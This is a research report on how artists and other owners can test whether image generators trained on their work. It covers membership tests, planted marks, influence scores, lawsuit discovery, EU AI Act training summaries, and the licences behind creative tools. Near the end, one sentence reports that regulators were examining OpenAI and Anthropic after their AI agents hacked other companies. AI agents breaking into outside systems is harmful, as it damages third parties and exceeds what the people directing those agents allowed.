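Rezaei and Liu also found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that membership inference tests often flag items that were not used in training but closely resemble items that were. This could be serious for Evox, the company suing over its car photographs, because a test might flag its photograph of a car when the developer had trained on somebody else's photograph of the same model of car.

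Detection is more likely to succeed when someone fine-tunes a model on a small collection, for example to imitate one illustrator. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian and Li, 2026) describes fine-tuned models as highly vulnerable to membership tests, which check whether a given picture was in the training data, and *CGI-DM* (2024) reports about 90 per cent accuracy on such models. Training pictures can also be extracted from fine-tuned models, although *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) found that this gets harder as the number of training pictures grows.

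### Testing a whole portfolio

An owner with many pictures can combine weak evidence from each. Dubiński and colleagues designed their method, CDI, for use in legal proceedings:

1. The owner gives an independent arbitrator a set of published pictures and an equally large set of comparable unpublished ones.
2. The arbitrator measures how the model responds to each picture, using existing membership tests and three new measurements.
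3. A simple scoring program learns from part of both sets which measurements best separate them, then scores the rest.
4. The arbitrator checks whether the published pictures score higher on average. The result counts as evidence only if chance would produce such a difference less than 1 per cent of the time.

The number of published pictures needed ranged from 70, for a model trained on 80,000 pictures, to 6,000, for one trained on about 1.3 million. Harrow's 200 drawings would have been enough for two of the eight models, if she had another 200 that she had never published. Commercial generators are trained on far more pictures, and larger training sets require larger portfolios.

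The arbitrator gets the best results with access to the model's weights, and needs about a third more pictures with access only to its noise predictions. On some models, the method still worked when the developer had left more than half of the portfolio out of the training data.

To check for false accusations, the researchers ran the test with two sets of unused pictures. The average p-value, the probability of such a difference arising by chance, was about 0.4, far above the 0.01 needed for a positive result. This is reassuring, but the average doesn't show how often a single test would have led to a false accusation.

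Qi and colleagues also pooled their results and could usually tell sets used in training from unused ones with only 30 pictures. Given one randomly chosen set of each kind, the used set would score higher more than 95 per cent of the time. If the comparison sets were fair, that would make portfolio tests practical for many illustrators without access to the model's weights.

### The comparison that owners rarely have

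Researchers can count false accusations in an experiment because they know which pictures the model was trained on. Harrow doesn't know this about a commercial generator. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership tests therefore can't prove that such a model was trained on her drawing. The false positive rate she needs is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | f was trained without x]

where f is the model, x is the drawing, T is the test's score and S is the range of scores that counts as evidence of use. To measure this directly, someone would have to retrain the generator many times without the drawing. That would be prohibitively expensive even if the developer shared its data and methods.

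Owners can instead compare the drawing with other pictures, but the comparison may be unfair. Works made after the training cut-off were certainly not used in training, but they may differ in subject or style, and the model may respond differently for that reason alone. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) uses recent uploads as its unused pictures, which carries this risk.

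Comparisons with unpublished works can also mislead, because artists tend to publish their better work. Publishing a work also changes what other people put on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model trained on reviews and Wikipedia pages, but not on the books, would still assign that name a higher probability than the rejected ones. Similarly, if fans had copied Harrow's harbour in their own drawings, a developer could exclude her drawings, train on theirs and still fail the test.

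Qi and colleagues partly answer this objection by filtering their pictures until a classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart. That addresses visible differences, but it can't confirm which pictures OpenAI used. Evox could have made a fairer comparison possible by withholding a random selection of pictures from each photo shoot before publishing the rest.

### Marks planted before publication

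Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests on marks that the owner chose at random before publication. Suppose Harrow picks one of 1,000 possible marks at random, adds it to her drawings and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, she ranks all 1,000 by how familiar the model seems with each. If the model wasn't trained on her mark, the mark is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance of finding it in the top k of N marks is then at most k/N, so counting a place in the top 10 as evidence of training gives a false positive rate of no more than 1 per cent. She doesn't need to retrain the model or find comparable pictures.

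She could also make two slightly different versions of each drawing and toss a coin to decide which to publish. If the developer used neither version, a test of the model should pick the published one as the likelier training data about half the time. With 200 drawings, the chance of the test picking the published version 120 times or more would then be about 0.3 per cent. *RepoMark* (2025) applies a similar idea to computer code.

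These guarantees limit false accusations, but a test may still miss real use. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) tested a two-version method on models that classify images. The method detected every case when marked pictures made up 1 per cent of the training data, but only 20 per cent of cases when they made up 0.1 per cent. Harrow's 200 drawings would make up 0.00002 per cent of a training set of a billion pictures.

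Other researchers have designed marks that appear in a generator's output. Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, blend a faint version of one secret image into every picture in a collection. They first split each picture into coarse patterns, such as broad areas of light, and fine ones, such as edges. They then calculate

X̂ = (1 − αM)X + αMV

where X describes the original picture's patterns, V the secret image's and X̂ the marked picture's. M is close to 1 for coarse patterns and smaller for fine ones. With α set to 0.02, the marked picture keeps at least 98 per cent of each original pattern. Marking takes 0.39 seconds per picture, and the owner needs only the suspect model's outputs to look for the mark.

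In eight tests on Pokémon pictures, the method detected an average of 91.1 per cent of images from models trained on marked pictures, with a 1 per cent false positive rate. Verdicts based on 30 images per model were 94.8 per cent accurate on average. The weakest result was for Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on pictures the researchers had altered, where accuracy fell to 58.5 per cent, not much better than guessing.

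Marks can also carry a message. In *HMARK*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) hid an eight-bit code in photographs of faces by slightly changing features such as make-up. They fine-tuned a model on marked photographs and identified the mark in its output with 98.57 per cent accuracy. Eight bits allow 256 different codes, so a picture library could give each licensee a differently marked copy and find out whose copy had leaked.

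Both teams tested models fine-tuned on marked collections, so their results are little evidence of whether either method would detect a few marked drawings in a training run with a billion pictures. Ho and colleagues calculated their false positive rate from comparison models trained on unmarked pictures, so an owner would have to persuade a court that the comparison was fair. Neither method can detect training on copies that developers downloaded before the owner added a mark.

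### Exposing a false claim of clean data

If a developer says it trained only on licensed pictures, a near-copy from its model of a drawing that Harrow never licensed would be good evidence against that claim. However, the developer might have bought a stolen copy from a picture library by mistake.

Failing to find a near-copy does not show that a work was not used in training. The best single-picture test in *CDI* missed more than 94 per cent of the pictures used in training, and attempts to extract training pictures from Stable Diffusion missed more than 99.9 per cent of even the most duplicated ones. Liu and Sharma note that statistical tests can usually establish only that data was used, not that it was unused. A developer can also block near-copies before users see them.

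A dishonest developer can disguise its training data too. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that fine-tunes a language model on 7,000 private conversations between patients and doctors, then claims to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. When the researchers paraphrased the private conversations before training, a standard membership test pointed to the wrong dataset. Lower scores should indicate use, but the private data scored 0.411 and the ChatGPT data 0.115. The researchers got better results by comparing the meaning and vocabulary of the model's answers with those of the private data.

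The equivalent trick with pictures is to have a generator redraw them before training. Ho and colleagues tried this on marked pictures, and their verdicts based on 30 images were still 100 per cent accurate. Watermarks that image generators add to their own output seem less durable. According to *BitMark* (2025), those used with diffusion models generally don't carry over to a new model trained on the output. Checking a model's output for a watermark might therefore fail to reveal that the "human-made" stock library pictures it was trained on came from another company's generator.

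### Estimating how much a picture influenced an output

Some companies, such as Bria, pay owners according to how much their pictures influenced each output. The most direct way to measure a picture's influence is to retrain the model without that picture and see how much less likely the output becomes.

Measuring a picture's influence by removing it and retraining the model can be misleading when the training data contains duplicates. Suppose a model scores 10 for its ability to produce a certain harbour scene if its training data includes Harrow's drawing, and 0 otherwise. If there are two copies, removing either one changes nothing, so each is given an influence of 0. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each copy adds over every possible order of adding the pictures. Whichever copy comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. But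 this requires even more retraining, because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of pictures.

In practice, companies have to rely on approximations. Software can compare how a training picture and an output would each change the model's weights, or it can measure how alike they look. The second method takes less computation, but it can credit a picture that resembles the output even if the model learned the scene from other pictures.

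Researchers can check such estimates of influence on small models by removing pictures and retraining, but this is much harder for commercial generators. Nasr and colleagues considered measuring influence by training hundreds of models, but rejected this because one large image model cost millions of dollars to train. Success on a small model is therefore only indirect evidence that payments based on estimates for a large model are accurate.

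A company can still use influence scores to divide a royalty pool by a consistent rule. Contributors would have more reason to trust the rule if the company published its method and tested it by retraining a smaller model without one partner's entire collection. But the scoring software only divides credit among the pictures the company gives it, so it cannot reveal that the company also trained on Harrow's drawing without recording it.

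### What a lawsuit can uncover

In a lawsuit, a court can order a developer to hand over records or let the other side inspect its training data. In the US, this process is called discovery, and judges commonly issue protective orders that restrict sensitive material to lawyers and approved experts. An expert could then search the data for Harrow's drawing with a perceptual fingerprint, or run a portfolio test on the weights.

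Inspections of training data can come with strict conditions. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a case brought by book authors, the two sides agreed in September 2024 that the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect the data on a secure computer without internet access, but could not bring phones or recording devices into the room. The same arrangement could work for pictures.

Inspection depends on what the developer kept, and the owner may have to argue that the developer's disclosure is incomplete, as with Meta's nine magazine issues.

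Searching training data is expensive. In The New York Times' case against OpenAI, the newspapers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on it. Getty and the film studios can pay for that kind of search. Harrow would first need enough evidence to file a plausible claim. If she hadn't registered her drawing before the alleged copying, US law would generally prevent her from recovering statutory damages or lawyers' fees, so the case could easily cost more than she could win.

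A class action, such as the one Sarah Andersen and other artists have proposed, would spread the cost. But confidentiality could still prevent the lawyers from telling artists outside the case whether their pictures were in the data.

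## How far creative tools have adopted logs and licences

An artist who sues may get to see a developer's training data, while regulators in medicine and finance can demand a description of it without a lawsuit.

### What regulators require in medicine and finance

Section 864.3750 of the Food and Drug Administration's device rules requires US companies that sell software for finding signs of disease on digital pathology slides to give the agency a detailed description of how they developed it, including any datasets used to train, tune or test it. The training cases must also represent the conditions likely to arise when the software is used, such as different ways of preparing slides.

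In the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own credit risk models to calculate its capital requirements. Under Article 175 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the bank must document those models, including the sources of the data it used to estimate them.

Each rule applies to one use, where bad data could lead to a missed cancer or an undercapitalised bank. Neither addresses whether the people who supplied the data agreed to its use for training. If a regulator copied these rules for image generators, developers would have to keep better records, but Nina Harrow, the fictional illustrator, would still need copyright law to settle whether a developer could use her harbour drawing.

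The EU's AI Act will add documentation duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring and many medical devices. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Making pictures is not in itself a high-risk use, so most creative tools will remain subject only to general AI and copyright law.

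### What the main tools offer

The table is current as of early December 2026. Most entries on summaries come from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group that grades those summaries. "Unclear" means the question is still open, not that the answer is no.

| Tool | Public summary | Source of data claimed | Indemnity | Outside certification | Checkable log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | Found | Licensed and out-of-copyright pictures | Some team and enterprise plans | None known | None known |
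| Getty Images' generator | Found | Licensed pictures, through Bria's model | Up to $50,000 per image; no cap for enterprise customers | None known | None known |
| Bria's generators | Found, except for FIBO 1.5 | Licensed pictures, plus other companies' components | Advertised | Certified in 2024; off the list by December 2025 | None known |
| Midjourney | Found | Licensed, public domain and unlicensed copyrighted works | Unclear | None known | None known |
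| OpenAI's image generators | Found | Public internet, licensed, user and synthetic data | Some business customers | None known | None known |
| Google's image and video generators | Missing | Unclear | Some business customers | None known | None known |
| Microsoft MAI-Image | Found | Includes crawled websites | Some business customers | None known | None known |
| Runway (video) | On neither of the lab's lists | Unclear, apart from a development deal with Getty | Unclear | None known | None known |
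| Picsart (design) | On neither of the lab's lists | Unclear, apart from a licence from Getty | Unclear | None known | None known |

In 2023, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced indemnities for business customers, but they did not promise that they had licensed all their training data. Customers need to check that their indemnity covers the image or video model they use.

No maker of a commercial creative tool is known to publish a training log that artists can search for individual works, or one that outsiders can check cryptographically. The checking methods are new, and researchers have tested them mainly on language models. Fairly Trained requires certified companies to keep training records but not to publish them.

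Bria may come closest to having both logs and licences. Its website menu lists a "Licensed Training Catalog" and a "Birth Certificate", which sound like records of the training pictures and of the generated ones. But a catalogue that Bria compiles itself could not prove that Bria had trained on nothing else. Stability trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on subsets of a searchable public list, so artists could arguably check more in 2022 than they can now with any tool in the table.

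### How many summaries companies have published

The AI Accountability Lab's researchers had only five summaries to review when they wrote for Tech Policy Press in early March 2026. Later that month, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that four companies and research groups, all with small or open-source models, had published summaries. The numbers then rose quickly.

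| Date | Summaries found | Models missing one | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | 5 | No count | |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 34% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 37% |

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share of models without one barely changed. Companies kept releasing new models, each of which may need its own summary. The lab also became stricter. In August it noticed that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related model Sol, and said it would aim to count such models separately.

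By December, the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. These are the image and video generators on its lists:

| Company | Summary found | Summary missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Firefly | |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.3 | FLUX.2 max, pro, dev and Klein |
| Bria | FIBO, Bria 3.2 | FIBO 1.5 |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, Seedream 5.0 Pro | |
| Google | | Veo 3.1, Imagen 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Gemini Omni |
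| Meta | Muse Image | |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2, 2.5 and 2.6 | |
| Midjourney | One summary for its image and video models | |
| OpenAI | GPT Images 2.0, ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare (not yet graded) | Sora 2 |

If Gemini Omni counts as a visual model, that makes 14 summaries found and 10 models missing one. MiniMax's H3, which is awaiting a grade, may also be a video generator. Google has published summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4, but the lab could not find any for Google's dedicated picture and video models.

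The lab's count is a minimum, since Getty Images has published a summary that appears on neither list. Midjourney's summary is dated 17 March, a week before the ADAPT Centre announced that only small and open-source models had one. The lab may therefore have found some summaries long after companies published them, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The list of missing summaries is also preliminary. Runway and Picsart could be absent from it because they don't need a summary or because the lab hasn't checked them.

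### How many licences and certificates exist

Training licences are harder to count because no law requires companies to announce them. In April 2026, Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing for Creative Works* listed 12 deals between visual libraries and named AI companies. Getty had four, with Bria, Nvidia, Picsart and Runway. Shutterstock had eight, with Apple, Amazon, Google, LG, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Reka AI. The Alliance labelled two of Getty's as development deals, so those two may not be licences to train.

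All 12 deals involved one of two libraries, which planned to merge but abandoned the plan in summer 2026, as Gould notes. A merger would have made one company a party to every visual deal on the list.

The April list leaves out many other deals, including Bria's with Envato and Alamy. Envato, a marketplace for stock photographs and video, tells its contributors that Bria trained image generators on their photographs and on stills from their videos. Digiday's *Startup debuts new AI models trained on Getty Images and other content* names Alamy as another of Bria's suppliers. Bria reports more than 30 data partners, which would bring the total above 40 if each has its own contract.

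The Copyright Alliance calls its list incomplete and leaves out confidential deals. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) notes that many publicly known deals have secret terms. It also describes a December 2025 agreement that gave OpenAI's video generator Sora access to more than 200 Disney characters. That deal let users make videos of the characters, which is different from letting OpenAI train on Disney's films.

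Adobe's main source of pictures is its contributor agreement with photographers, which would not add to a count of deals. Such a count is therefore a poor measure of how many pictures companies have licensed, and an even poorer measure of how many artists knowingly agreed.

Certificates are much rarer. Fairly Trained launched in January 2024 with nine certified companies, including the image company Bria. It added five more that March, all of which made text, speech or music tools, according to its *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*. Bria was the only visual company among those 14, and it has since left the list. Fairly Trained may have certified other visual tools since March 2024.

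### What the AI Office has done since August

Separate rules on labelling AI-generated content also took effect on 2 August, the day enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies must mark what their generators produce, which gives artists no information about the training data but could help libraries keep AI-generated pictures out of datasets sold as human-made.

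According to 高, the Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections, impose fines and make a company withdraw a model. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter for training data because a company's engineers know which pictures they downloaded.

The Office sent its first formal letters on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", although Mätzler thought they were less simple than the title suggests. The Commission asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reports. It contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to reply.

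Google would be an obvious company for the Commission to contact because its summaries are missing, but it did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had done so. Companies' replies to the Commission are not public, so artists cannot use them to learn what a company trained on.

The Office's best-known investigation so far concerns AI agents, not art. In October it was examining OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

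The procedure for imposing fines was also unfinished in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would normally give the Office five years to act. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Office could therefore still penalise a company in the 2030s for a summary published in 2026, and an illustrator who wants to know which crawler to block could wait years for enforcement.

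News coverage up to early December reports no fine for a missing or incomplete summary. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, said it was difficult to predict how the Office would use its powers. Four months is too short to conclude that the Office will be lenient, especially since it spent the first three weeks preparing its questions.

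### What drives adoption

The EU deadline is the most likely explanation for most of the summaries. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published one in early March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish them took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that companies were plausibly delaying until somebody else published the first full summary. They could do so until August 2026 without risking a fine.

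On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The last three may have responded to the Commission's letters, or they may already have been working on their summaries.

The rise is weak evidence of voluntary adoption because the law required most of these summaries. It also does not prove that the threat of fines caused them all, because some companies needed time to fill in a new form, many of the models did not exist in March, and the lab may have become better at finding documents.

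Summaries published before they were due are better evidence that some companies would disclose without being forced to. PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025) suggests that Bria released Bria 3.2 in June 2025, which would give the company until August 2027 to publish a summary. It published one in January 2026, about a year and a half early. Microsoft has published summaries for several old language models, including Phi-1 from 2023. But Bria published FIBO's summary nine months late, and the lab has not found one for FIBO 1.5.

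#### Corporate buyers

Business customers seem to have influenced licensing more than disclosure. When Bria released its 2025 model, it answered the question of whether it had used licensed data with "YES. Every. Single. Image." and claimed that the model outperformed Adobe Firefly 4.0. Bria's description on the website of Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, links its licensed data to its ability to indemnify customers. Companies probably would not advertise these promises so prominently if no customers cared about them, but the advertising does not show how many sales result.

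A customer whose supplier promises to pay for a lawsuit has less reason to ask for a training log. This may explain why large suppliers offer indemnities while none is known to offer a checkable log. Orr says one purpose of disclosure laws is to help customers choose between AI systems, but Midjourney has tens of millions of users despite having the lowest transparency grade of any visual model the lab has assessed. Many people who make pictures for themselves probably never look at a summary.

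#### Lawsuits

Lawsuits encourage companies to buy licences, because a contract is safer than an untested fair use defence. Lawsuits may also discourage disclosure. The AI Accountability Lab noticed in August that the summaries listed none of the data sources at issue in AI training lawsuits, although the companies may not have used those sources for the models in question.

Courts can obtain far more information than the EU form requires. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin approved a procedure, agreed to by both sides, for Midjourney to hand over its training data to Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers.

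Midjourney's public summary had not named any websites. The studios' lawyers should now be able to search the actual pictures, although the collection may not show which ones Midjourney used in each training run. Harrow gains nothing directly from this, because she is not a party to the case and the lawyers have no duty to look for her drawing.

#### Public pressure

Artists' campaigns have made training data a political issue, but they have had less visible effect on what companies publish. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reported in March that the European Parliament had called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training. Open Future sees broad political agreement that the existing transparency rules are too weak. Neither the vote nor Phelan's petition in the UK has yet created a new duty for developers. Some companies still kept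 their training data secret in early 2026, despite years of public complaints from artists.
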